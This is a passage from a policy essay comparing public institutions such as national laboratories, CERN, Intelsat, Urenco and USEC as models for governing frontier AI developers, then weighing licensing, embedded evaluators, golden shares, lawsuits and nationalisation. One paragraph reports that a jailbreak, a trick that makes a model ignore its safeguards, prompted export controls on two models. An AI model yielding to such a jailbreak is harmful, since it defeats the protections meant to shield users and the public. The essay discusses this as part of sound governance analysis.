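| Owner | Federal government | Member states | Comsat: shareholders. Intelsat: national telephone bodies | Britain, the Netherlands and two German utilities | Federal government, then shareholders |
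| Funding | Mostly federal budget | Contributions by national income | Members' capital and user charges | Owners' capital and sales | Sales, later also federal support |
| Who appoints the leaders | Contractor, with government approval | Council of states, by two-thirds | Intelsat: its board, confirmed by member states | Owners | President, then shareholders |
| Access to results | Open unless secret or proprietary | Published | Equal prices for all users | Secret; exports need three governments' consent | Fuel sold to customers |
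| Safeguards against capture | Conflict-of-interest rules and new bidders | No products to sell, no government instructions to staff | Limits on votes | Committee of governments | Conditions on the sale |
| Outcome | Still running after 80 years | A world leader in its field | Privatised in 2001 | Still a major supplier, but a spy took its designs | Bankrupt in 2014 |

### Laboratories that the government owns but does not run

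The US government built its first national laboratories to develop the atomic bomb. The army had money and land, but universities were better at recruiting physicists. So the government paid the University of California to employ the staff and run the site at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The Department of Energy now owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them.

Under these contracts, the department sets the mission and owns the buildings and equipment. It reimburses the contractor's costs and pays a fee, part of which can depend on performance. The contractor employs the scientists and chooses the director, subject to the department's approval. When a contract ends, the department can invite other bidders, and most of the staff stay on under the winner. The government can therefore replace a laboratory's management without losing its scientists, which OpenAI's board could not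 do in 2023.

The government has used this power. In February 2014, a drum of radioactive waste packed at Los Alamos burst in an underground repository, which stopped taking waste for nearly three years. The department cut the contractor's fee for that year by about 90% and later gave the contract to another group, although the University of California belonged to both groups. The possibility of such penalties had not prevented the carelessness that led to the accident.

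Federal rules require contractor-run laboratories to avoid conflicts of interest and bar them from using their privileged access to compete with private companies. Directors of the weapons laboratories must also assess each year whether the country's nuclear weapons are safe and reliable, after a separate team of experts has challenged the evidence. The cabinet secretaries who receive these assessments must pass them to the president unchanged, though they may add comments. No comparable rule guarantees that an AI company's technical staff can reach its trustees.

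Pay is the model's main weakness in competing with industry. Federal law limits how much of a contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse. The limit started at $487,000 in 2014 and rises with wages, but few laboratory scientists earn close to it. Even entry-level jobs at Anthropic pay more than most of these scientists earn, and come with shares. Laboratory staff get no shares, so they don't lose a fortune if they report a problem. But a laboratory can recruit only those top AI researchers who care a lot about its mission or equipment.

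Laboratories without shareholders can still act in their own interest. They depend on Congress and the department for money, so their managers have a reason to favour projects that keep budgets high. An AI laboratory on this model might exaggerate a foreign threat to win funding, whereas a company would play down a danger to protect sales.

### CERN and the rule of open results

After the Second World War, European countries could not individually afford accelerators like those in the United States. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reproduces early documents from the effort to build a joint laboratory, including a 1949 message from the physicist Louis de Broglie and a 1950 UNESCO resolution. Government representatives took 18 months to draft a treaty, which came into force in 1954.

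CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives every member state one vote on the council, however much it pays. The council decides most questions by simple majority, but needs two-thirds to approve the budget or appoint the director-general. Contributions depend on each country's average national income over three years. A government that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote.

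CERN's director-general and staff may not take instructions from any government. CERN may not do military work, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. These rules protect it well from commercial capture because they leave little for an investor to own. CERN's staff invented the World Wide Web, and the laboratory put the software in the public domain in 1993. Companies elsewhere made fortunes from the web.

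CERN has kept its members' support for over seventy years and made major discoveries, including the Higgs boson in 2012, on a modest budget. Member states contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs (roughly $1.5 billion) a year, enough to cover about eight days of Anthropic's commitments for the year after September 2026.

CERN has also worked slowly. In 1994 its council approved the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator later used to discover the Higgs boson, but the machine did not run until 2008. Physicists could accept the delay because the particles they wanted to study would not change. CERN's rule of publishing results openly also suits particle physics, where discoveries rarely help anyone cause harm. A laboratory studying how AI models could attack computer networks would have to keep some results secret, which would make its work harder for outsiders to check.

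### Comsat, Intelsat and votes tied to use

Satellites could earn money almost immediately. The telephone company AT&T paid for Telstar, an experimental communications satellite that NASA launched in July 1962. The next month, Congress passed a law creating Comsat, a private company that would develop a commercial satellite system for the United States.

Congress tried to stop the telephone companies from controlling Comsat. Under U.S. Congress' *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, communications companies could together own up to half of its voting shares, and no other shareholder could own more than 10%. The communications companies elected six of the fifteen directors, other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. Kennedy told Comsat's founders to seek "the widest possible ownership by private investors". But Comsat was legally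 a for-profit company, and the president's three appointees could not outvote the other twelve directors.

Comsat then became the American member of Intelsat, an international organisation set up in 1964 to own a global satellite network. The founding treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), gave members votes in proportion to their share of the costs. Comsat, which also managed the system, had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each.

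Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member had, so Comsat had to find allies. If members could not agree on certain budgets, contracts or launches within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points, just more than Britain could supply alone. But the other members together had only 39%, so they could never act without Comsat. Countries that joined later could have at most 17% between them, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion:

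61% × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 50.6%

Comsat would therefore keep a majority even if new members took up their full allowance. The United States used its technology to get favourable terms, but agreed to negotiate a permanent structure within a few years.

The permanent treaty, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites. Votes on the board were proportional to most kinds of use, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them. A decision could pass with the support of at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or of all but three governors regardless of voting shares. One large user alone could therefore block the first route but not the second. Each country had one vote in a separate assembly, and an international director general replaced Comsat as manager. As other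 countries used the system more, the American share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s.

Intelsat charged every user the same rate for the same type of service, so poor countries got access on equal terms. Tying votes to use made sense because Intelsat's users were also the people it was meant to serve. For AI, the same formula would give the biggest customers most of the votes, even though an accident caused by a model may also harm people who never use one.

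Intelsat's public structure became less useful as the problem it was created to solve disappeared. Governments at first protected Intelsat from competition because a global satellite system was risky and expensive, according to *Telecommunications*, testimony to Congress from its audit agency, GAO (Hecker, 2005). By the 1980s, private companies could build their own systems. President Reagan opened the American market to rivals in 1984, and PanAmSat began launching satellites in 1988. The new companies complained that Intelsat often paid no tax, could not be sued, and belonged partly to the national bodies that decided whether competitors could enter their markets. Intelsat's own members complained that intergovernmental decisions took too long.

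Intelsat became a private company in 2001, and a small intergovernmental body remained to monitor its public service obligations. Private investors bought it in 2005. It went bankrupt in 2020 under heavy debts, and its creditors took it over. The Luxembourg satellite company SES bought it in July 2025 for $3.1 billion (SES 2025). Private ownership damaged the company's finances but did not necessarily undermine its mission, since by then customers could get international communications from many suppliers. The same sequence would be much more worrying for AI if the technology remained dangerous after it became cheap.

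### Urenco under three governments

In the 1960s, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands each made progress on the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium with far less electricity than the older American method. They wanted to sell reactor fuel without helping more countries build nuclear weapons. Their Treaty of Almelo (*Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1971) separates the business from its supervision.

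Urenco, the company created under the treaty, runs the plants commercially. A Joint Committee, with one representative from each government, decides questions about secrecy, safeguards and the export of equipment, materials or know-how. It also approves the sites of major plants and changes in Urenco's ownership. Its decisions must be unanimous, so each government has a veto. Urenco must carry out the committee's directives.

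The treaty also reduced competition between the three countries. None of them could support commercial centrifuge enrichment outside the partnership, and each had to offer new commercial research programmes to the joint enterprise first. Each government therefore had less reason to relax its rules to help a domestic company compete. If AI companies in different countries had to work through one enterprise, their governments might find it easier to accept delays.

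A government may leave the Almelo partnership with a year's notice once the treaty has been in force for ten years, but its commitments on safeguards, secrecy and weapons continue until the parties replace them. The arrangement has lasted more than half a century and allowed Urenco to grow. Laka Foundation's *URENCO 1970‒2020*, written by critics of the industry, describes the company as a major player on the world market that faced overcapacity in 2020. Britain announced in 2013 that it wanted to sell its third of the company, but no sale followed.

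The treaty did badly at protecting knowledge. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor on the project from 1972 and left for Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers. He helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The governments could veto every official export, but this did not stop an employee from taking the designs.

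### USEC and a public duty sold to shareholders

The US government enriched uranium in its own plants from the 1940s. Congress created USEC in 1992 as a government corporation to take over the work. According to the record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the case for selling USEC was that it sold its services to private customers, so many in Congress thought the government should not run it.

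The U.S. Code required USEC's privatisation to protect a reliable domestic supply of uranium and enrichment, and to raise as much money as possible without compromising that supply. USEC's stock market flotation in July 1998 raised $1.9 billion, about $800 million more than the government had expected, according to GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* (1995), a summary that GAO later updated.

But USEC also had a job that conflicted with its commercial interests. Russia had agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of weapons uranium from dismantled warheads and sell it as reactor fuel over 20 years, and USEC was the American buyer. Every delivery made the world safer but replaced fuel that USEC could have made in its own plants.

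GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) describes the conflict that followed. USEC paid Russia a fixed price, adjusted for inflation, so its expected profits fell when market prices dropped. In 1999 it considered resigning as the government's agent unless it received $200 million. The energy secretary doubted that USEC needed the money, and USEC stayed without it after concluding that leaving would cost more. It told GAO that its priority as a private company was to remain profitable and maintain value for shareholders. A government committee was supposed to have a procedure for replacing USEC but had not prepared one.

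The conditions on the sale also proved weak. USEC had promised the Treasury to keep both of its plants open until 2005, but it could close one if its credit rating fell below investment grade, which was when keeping both open would be difficult. The rating fell in February 2000, and in June USEC announced that it would close its plant in Ohio. The Department of Energy then announced that it would spend $630 million, partly on keeping the plant ready to restart.

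Regulators had little leverage either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was not allowed to certify USEC's plants if doing so would make domestic supply less reliable. It reviewed the company's finances but decided that withdrawing the certificate would itself harm supply. A government that relied on one AI company for its defences could face the same difficulty.

USEC stopped enriching uranium in May 2013 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014) attributes its troubles partly to lower demand after the Fukushima nuclear accident and partly to competitors' better technology. USEC's last plant relied on a 60-year-old process and used as much electricity as the city of Memphis. By April 2014, the government had contributed about $280 million towards the company's new centrifuges. The government then asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory to manage the centrifuge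 project, and the laboratory's contractor planned to hire USEC to do the work.

Privatisation alone does not explain this failure. The government had abandoned its own centrifuge programme in 1985, while it still owned the business, to back a laser method that USEC dropped in 1999. A public owner could have chosen equally badly, but it could also have kept a loss-making plant open for national security without answering to shareholders. The Russian programme did eventually succeed, with all 500 tonnes diluted and delivered by 2013.

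The bankruptcy also left the country without a plant that used American enrichment technology. Urenco had opened a plant in New Mexico, but the Department of Energy maintains that international agreements prevent it from using foreign technology to make material for weapons. The Almelo partners had therefore kept some control over their technology even inside the United States. The American government had lost a capability it considered essential by selling its own producer.

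### How AI differs

When governments founded these institutions, they usually had something that companies needed. In the 1940s they controlled the bomb project's money and secrets, and in 1962 AT&T could build a satellite but needed NASA's rocket to launch it. That dependence gave Congress leverage to set the terms before a private satellite network existed. AI companies already have the best models, most of the leading researchers and far more computing power than any public laboratory. Oak Ridge's Frontier, the world's fastest publicly ranked supercomputer when it opened in 2022, cost about $600 million, which is roughly three days of Anthropic's commitments. A government can still influence companies through export controls, electricity, land and its own purchases, but it would start behind them in AI, whereas Los Alamos had the first working bomb.

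Developers can also sell AI models as soon as they are ready. CERN does not sell its discoveries, and only governments may buy nuclear weapons, so CERN and Los Alamos never had to choose between a safer product and a larger market. A public AI laboratory could avoid that choice by refusing to sell its models, but taxpayers would then have to cover the whole cost. If it did sell them, Urenco would be a better precedent than CERN, because Urenco's managers pursue sales but cannot export a centrifuge just because a customer will pay for it.

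That kind of supervision is harder when the technology changes quickly. Almelo's committee can take weeks over an export licence because a plant takes years to build. OpenAI paused training, launched a new model and paused again in less than two months in 2026. If three governments had to agree on every model, they might approve models without proper review or fall behind less careful developers. They could instead agree on safety thresholds in advance and let one official stop a release at once, with the committee deciding later whether to lift the order. Proposals to copy CERN or Intelsat for AI would need a similar arrangement, because a council that meets a few times a year cannot supervise weekly changes to a model.

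Knowledge about AI spreads even more easily than centrifuge designs. Khan's stolen drawings saved Pakistan years of research, but Pakistan still had to buy special metals, build thousands of machines and learn to run them. Anyone who steals a finished model's weights can copy them in hours and needs only enough computers to run them. Researchers also take what they know from one company to another, and many publish their methods. A public institution could keep its own models secure, as the weapons laboratories try to do with their designs, but this would not stop a private company from building an equally dangerous model. Almelo's member governments dealt with that problem among themselves by agreeing not to support rival projects, which they could do because each already controlled its country's centrifuge work.

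## Can government steer private developers without owning them?

Unlike the governments behind Urenco, the US government does not control its country's leading AI developers, yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market with a single letter. The government can therefore stop a private developer, but it has no settled public rules for deciding when to do so.

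### Approval before release

If a company needs official approval to launch a model, its directors no longer make the final decision. In the example of a delay that costs $10 billion, an official would decide and would not have to consider lost sales. On the five tests, requiring approval improves enforcement, and the company cannot undo the requirement alone. But the requirement does not change the company's purpose, control or funding, so the company will still want to launch and will press the official to agree.

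The present federal system is voluntary on paper. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, tells the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might never qualify. The developer of a covered model can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom officials help to select. The order disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to the law journal Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute authorising it.

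Ten days later, the Commerce Department invoked export law in a letter telling Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" about the models' vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

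Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this the worst version of a licensing regime. Amazon had apparently reported a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and the government acted without a formal test or an agreed threshold. Because the administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of Claude, outsiders could not tell whether it was worried about safety or punishing a company it disliked. Export law is also poorly suited to the danger, because a company able to check its users' nationality could have kept selling an unsafe model to Americans.

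Even so, the letter led to extra safeguards in under three weeks, and other developers noticed. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before the broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. A White House official denied approving releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

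The framework was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, warns that a president could give his own party early access to a model and refuse it to the other party, or hold back one company's model while his family invests in a competitor. It has no evidence that either has happened, but secret rules would make such favours hard to detect. The Center would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review.

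### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals would put such powers into a statute. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them on 4 December, when none had become law:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
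| Who tests the models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over releases | Government can block a dangerous model | Every advanced model needs approval | Government can block a dangerous model |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Conditions for a licence | Binding |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The July version of FRONTIER, however, would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported it. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also defined catastrophic risk narrowly, requiring a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion of damage.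 A slow loss of human control with no single incident would not obviously count.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the critics' worry about racing. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Because Anthropic's business plan relies on such research, the oversight requirement could restrain the company's strategy as well as its individual products. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, and only the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once.

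All three have little time left to pass. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The sponsors will probably have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control, and the president could veto any bill it passes.

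A future law must also specify what happens when the regulator does nothing. In 1960 a new drug could go on sale in the United States after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the sedative thalidomide for the agency, repeatedly found the application incomplete. This kept the drug off the market long enough for doctors in Europe to link it to severe birth defects. Congress then required every new drug to have the agency's approval before it could be sold. MONITOR follows this later model, whereas a power to block works only if officials use it in time, as Kelsey did.

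Under required approval, an understaffed agency either delays harmless models or lets dangerous ones through. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

Companies might also challenge a licence as a restriction on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but would build in constitutional protections anyway. In 1965, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court to defend a ban. Similar rules for AI could provide such protections, and would also make it harder for a president to use licences against a company he disliked.

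### Examiners inside the company

Regulators can judge a model only if they know roughly what its developer knows. Two companies have given outsiders inside access without being legally required to. One of them, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access like that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto a report. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

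OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for each to examine part of the company's work. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays. A delay could matter more than a redaction because a warning published after a launch cannot prevent the launch.

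Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but the law guarantees bank examiners access, and their agencies can order a bank to stop a practice or remove its managers. METR has no power to give orders, though it can inform the public, while bank examiners must keep their findings confidential. METR's reports would have more effect if someone with power, such as Anthropic's trustees, acted on them.

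Regulators with legal powers do not always use them, either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix them.

The Trump administration prefers auditors hired by the companies. On 29 September it signed an accord, which carries no penalties, with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that reviews by company boards and standards for controlling models are due in January.

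Auditors have a reason to please a company that chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

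Congress could apply the same design to AI by charging developers a fee and letting an agency assign the auditors. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model is safe, so auditors might still miss many problems, but they would have less reason to ignore the ones they found. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government could do the assessments itself, faster and more independently.

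### A public share in the company

Approval and audits work from outside. In 2025 the federal government also acquired rights inside two companies, on very different terms.

The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel pays no dividend. It lets the government appoint a director, veto plant closures and relocation, and block cuts to the investment that Nippon Steel promised. The company's charter gives these powers to Donald Trump personally while he is president, and afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce Departments.

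Unlike at U.S. Steel, where it has a say without a financial stake, the government has a financial stake in the chipmaker Intel but hardly any say. It bought 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants and contract money it had already promised the company. According to Intel's August 2025 announcement, the government would have no board seat or special information rights, and would vote with the board on most matters. It could buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories.

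The U.S. Steel approach suits AI better than the Intel one. A golden share could require a developer to get the government's consent before releasing a model that has failed an agreed test, or moving its most capable models abroad. That would change who controls the company, which is the second of the five tests. An Intel-style stake would mainly change the government's incentives. At the offer price, Anthropic is worth about $1.4 trillion, so a safety rule that cut its value by a tenth would cost a government that owned 9.9% of the company about $14 billion.

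The golden share's weakness is that its holder can use the vetoes for purposes other than safety. If the Defense Department had held one in Anthropic in February 2026, it might have used its vetoes to bargain for the military uses that Anthropic refused. An independent agency whose leaders serve fixed terms, with a short list of safety vetoes, would be a safer holder than the president. The government would also need a way to get the share. It was able to demand one from Nippon Steel because the company's purchase, as a foreign one, needed government approval. It has no such leverage over an American developer with American owners unless Congress creates it or the company wants something from the government, such as public land or a loan.

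### Regulating AI like a utility

States have long controlled private electricity companies without buying them. A utility gets a monopoly in its area, and in return it must serve everyone there at prices that a public commission sets. The commission usually works from a formula:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

This would address the third test, money. If the commission judged a year's delay prudent, the developer could recover the $10 billion through its prices. A limit on returns would also make winning a race less profitable, as OpenAI's profit caps once did.

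But a utility can pass on its costs because its customers can't switch to another supplier. A developer that raised prices to pay for caution would lose business to its rivals, unless the government kept them out of the market. The formula also rewards companies for buying equipment. Averch and Johnson showed in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962) that a company overinvests if its allowed return is higher than the cost of raising money. If a developer could raise money at 8% and earn 10%, every extra $10 billion of data centres would add $200 million a year to its profit. A policy meant to slow the race could therefore increase investment in computing power.

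The duty to serve everyone also suits AI developers poorly, since Anthropic limited the danger from Mythos by refusing most customers. Legislators would do better to borrow individual duties, such as reporting every serious incident or getting permission before building a very large data centre.

### Rewriting the company's own duties

Marquis would change the public benefit corporation (PBC) instead. Besides measurable targets, he wants directors with proven expertise in AI safety and ethics, annual public reports audited by independent experts, and a chief ethics officer who can halt a product. These reforms would define the company's purpose more precisely and give outsiders evidence to use against the company. The ethics officer would need protection from dismissal, because a chief executive who wants to launch could otherwise replace the officer with someone more compliant.

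Marquis calls shareholder lawsuits a hollow remedy because the harm from AI falls mostly on other people. Letting those people sue would achieve little on its own, because the safe harbour for directors would usually defeat their suits, as it would a shareholder's. Legislators would also have to strengthen directors' duty, for instance by extending OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions to every frontier developer.

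A stronger duty that anyone could enforce would invite suits from competitors and from people hoping for a settlement. California already limits this risk for charities, where its attorney general can authorise a private person to sue in his place. This brings in outside money and expertise while a public official screens the cases. The same arrangement could work for PBCs.

Companies can escape a state's strict corporate law by reincorporating elsewhere, as Tesla did in 2024 when it moved from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, a 2018 bill that never passed, would have prevented this by requiring companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to hold a federal charter. Their employees would have elected at least 40% of the directors, and the government could have revoked a company's charter for repeated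 and serious lawbreaking. A charter requirement for frontier developers alone would affect far fewer companies and might meet less resistance.

### Going to court

Courts can act under existing law while Congress debates. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*). The state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case involves an identifiable victim and an incident that OpenAI itself called a "warning shot", so a judge can examine what the company did without predicting the future of AI. The suit also eases the worry that California's economic stake in OpenAI would keep the state from acting.

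Four days earlier, nonprofits including Public Citizen had gone much further and asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models, citing California's laws against unfair business practices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). An order against all five would address the objection that a company that stops alone just falls behind, though it would not bind developers in China.

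That case faces higher hurdles. Private plaintiffs can sue under California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property, although the state's supreme court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by diverting resources to fight the practice it is challenging. Judges may also leave a complex question of economic policy to the legislature. The nonprofits rely partly on the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If this argument succeeds, executives at other companies may decide it is safer not to give such warnings.

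Suits for damages also protect people outside the case, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. The SAFE AI Act would strengthen that incentive by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. For the largest disasters, though, the incentive is too weak. Suppose a launch carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, which would justify the year's delay. But a company worth $1.4 trillion can lose at most that much, so its expected loss is only $1.4 billion, and it launches. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap but not close it, since no insurer could cover $10 trillion.

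### Does good regulation make structure unimportant?

Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, wants a law under which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). On this view, an AI company's charter matters no more to safety than an airline's does. The opposing view is that AI companies are rich enough to write the rules themselves, and will do so unless their structure first gives them a reason not to. Its supporters can cite *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), which interprets the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress as a victory of business interests over safety.

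Taken literally, the demand that companies be aligned first is unworkable, because hardly anyone except a legislature could force a new structure on unwilling owners, and a Congress too weak to regulate developers would also be too weak to restructure them. The lobbying has also been less effective than this view predicts. Within seven weeks of the leak, members of Congress had made three stronger proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws.

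But aviation supports Jacobs less than it first appears to. American regulators had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Boeing's pilots misled the regulators about a new flight-control system. Congress tightened the rules in 2020, after two crashes had killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. AI regulators would depend on developers even more, because the companies know their models best and change them every few weeks.

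A company's structure therefore still matters where the law relies on the company's honesty, such as in deciding which test results to report or whether a strange incident is serious. Directors who are barred from weighing profit in safety decisions have less reason to hide bad news from a regulator, and a trust with its own experts could notice if managers hide it. Legislators can act before companies have such boards, and they could also make such boards a condition of a licence.

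Corporate structure also matters when the danger comes from the government. A licensing law would not have helped Anthropic refuse the Pentagon, because the officials pressuring the company belonged to the administration that would have issued the licence. A charter that named the forbidden uses would give leaders less determined than Amodei a legal reason to refuse.

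## Should government take over the existing laboratories?

Regulation leaves a developer's owners in place, along with their reasons to launch. In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders proposed replacing the owners of OpenAI and Anthropic by turning the companies into US government agencies if they lose investors' support and begin to collapse.

### A takeover after a crash

Schneier and Sanders thought a collapse was plausible because frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. Chinese and open-source competitors are only a few months behind and give similar models away. Schneier and Sanders considered returning OpenAI to its nonprofit roots or moving both companies into universities, but preferred public ownership.

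They would split each company in two. A public agency similar to a national laboratory would develop the models under congressional supervision. Local or regional utilities would own the data centres, and regulators would limit their prices. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would accept civil service pay or leave. The models would carry no advertising and be trained only on licensed data. The agency would decide how much to spend on training by weighing the cost against the public benefit. It would try to make AI useful to society instead of pursuing the "fanciful and anti-social goal" of supplanting humans with artificial general intelligence.

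Investors have since welcomed Anthropic. Its shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, 7% above the offer price, according to Zinner. OpenAI is more likely to collapse, because it was still losing money in June, but investors valued it at $852 billion at the time.

The trigger suits a financial crisis better than a safety problem. Government would step in once investors decided the technology could not make money, but critics worry most about models powerful enough to be both profitable and dangerous. An agency founded on the belief that general intelligence is a fantasy would also have little reason to prepare for losing control of it.

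Waiting for a crash does have a legal advantage, because creditors are paid first in a bankruptcy and shareholders usually get nothing. In 2009 the US government put about $50 billion into General Motors, took 61% of the company that emerged from bankruptcy, and sold its last shares in 2013 at a loss of about $11 billion. The old shareholders lost everything, and the government owed them no compensation. If Anthropic went bankrupt, though, suppliers that had lent it money would have a claim on whatever the government wanted to buy.

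### Purchase, seizure, merger or gradual control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can confuse as much as it clarifies, because people use it for at least four different things.

In a purchase, the government pays the owners for their rights. Schneier and Sanders propose buying cheaply, after a crash. Senator Bernie Sanders would instead take half of each company through a one-time 50% tax payable in stock, which would go into a public investment fund (Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders proposes having government take half of Anthropic and OpenAI*). OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026, and President Trump has discussed "partnerships" that would give the government a share of the profits, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Ma (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former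 AI adviser, opposes the senator's bill. Fortune (2026) objects that a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year is really a bailout. Quartz warns that allies might come to distrust American AI companies as the United States distrusted China's Huawei.

In a seizure, the government takes a company against its owners' will. The national security journalist Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the owners to get nothing, because he sees AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He would seize the companies under the Korean War-era Defense Production Act.

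A merger would combine the leading laboratories in one national project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would organise such a project, much like the one that built the atomic bomb, to stay ahead of China.

Cheng (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, expects the government to gain control gradually, without taking ownership, through contracts, security rules, officials stationed in the laboratories and limits on who may buy a model. (The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses "soft" nationalisation to mean equity stakes, and rejects both the soft and the hard kind.) Cheng's forecast fits well with events in 2026, when officials took two Anthropic models off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back another. Gradual control needs no purchase money and no vote in Congress, so it is the most likely of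 the four. But the owners keep their interest in profit, officials gain growing influence over the models, and no law requires either group to put the public's long-term interest first.

### What the law allows

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation". Courts normally set this at the property's market value on the day of the taking. Officials can't reduce the payment by threatening a company first, because courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the planned taking. Ackerman's confiscation would therefore probably end with a court ordering the Treasury to pay. Senator Sanders calls his measure a tax, which does not normally require compensation, but the companies would argue that taking half the stock of a few firms is really a seizure.

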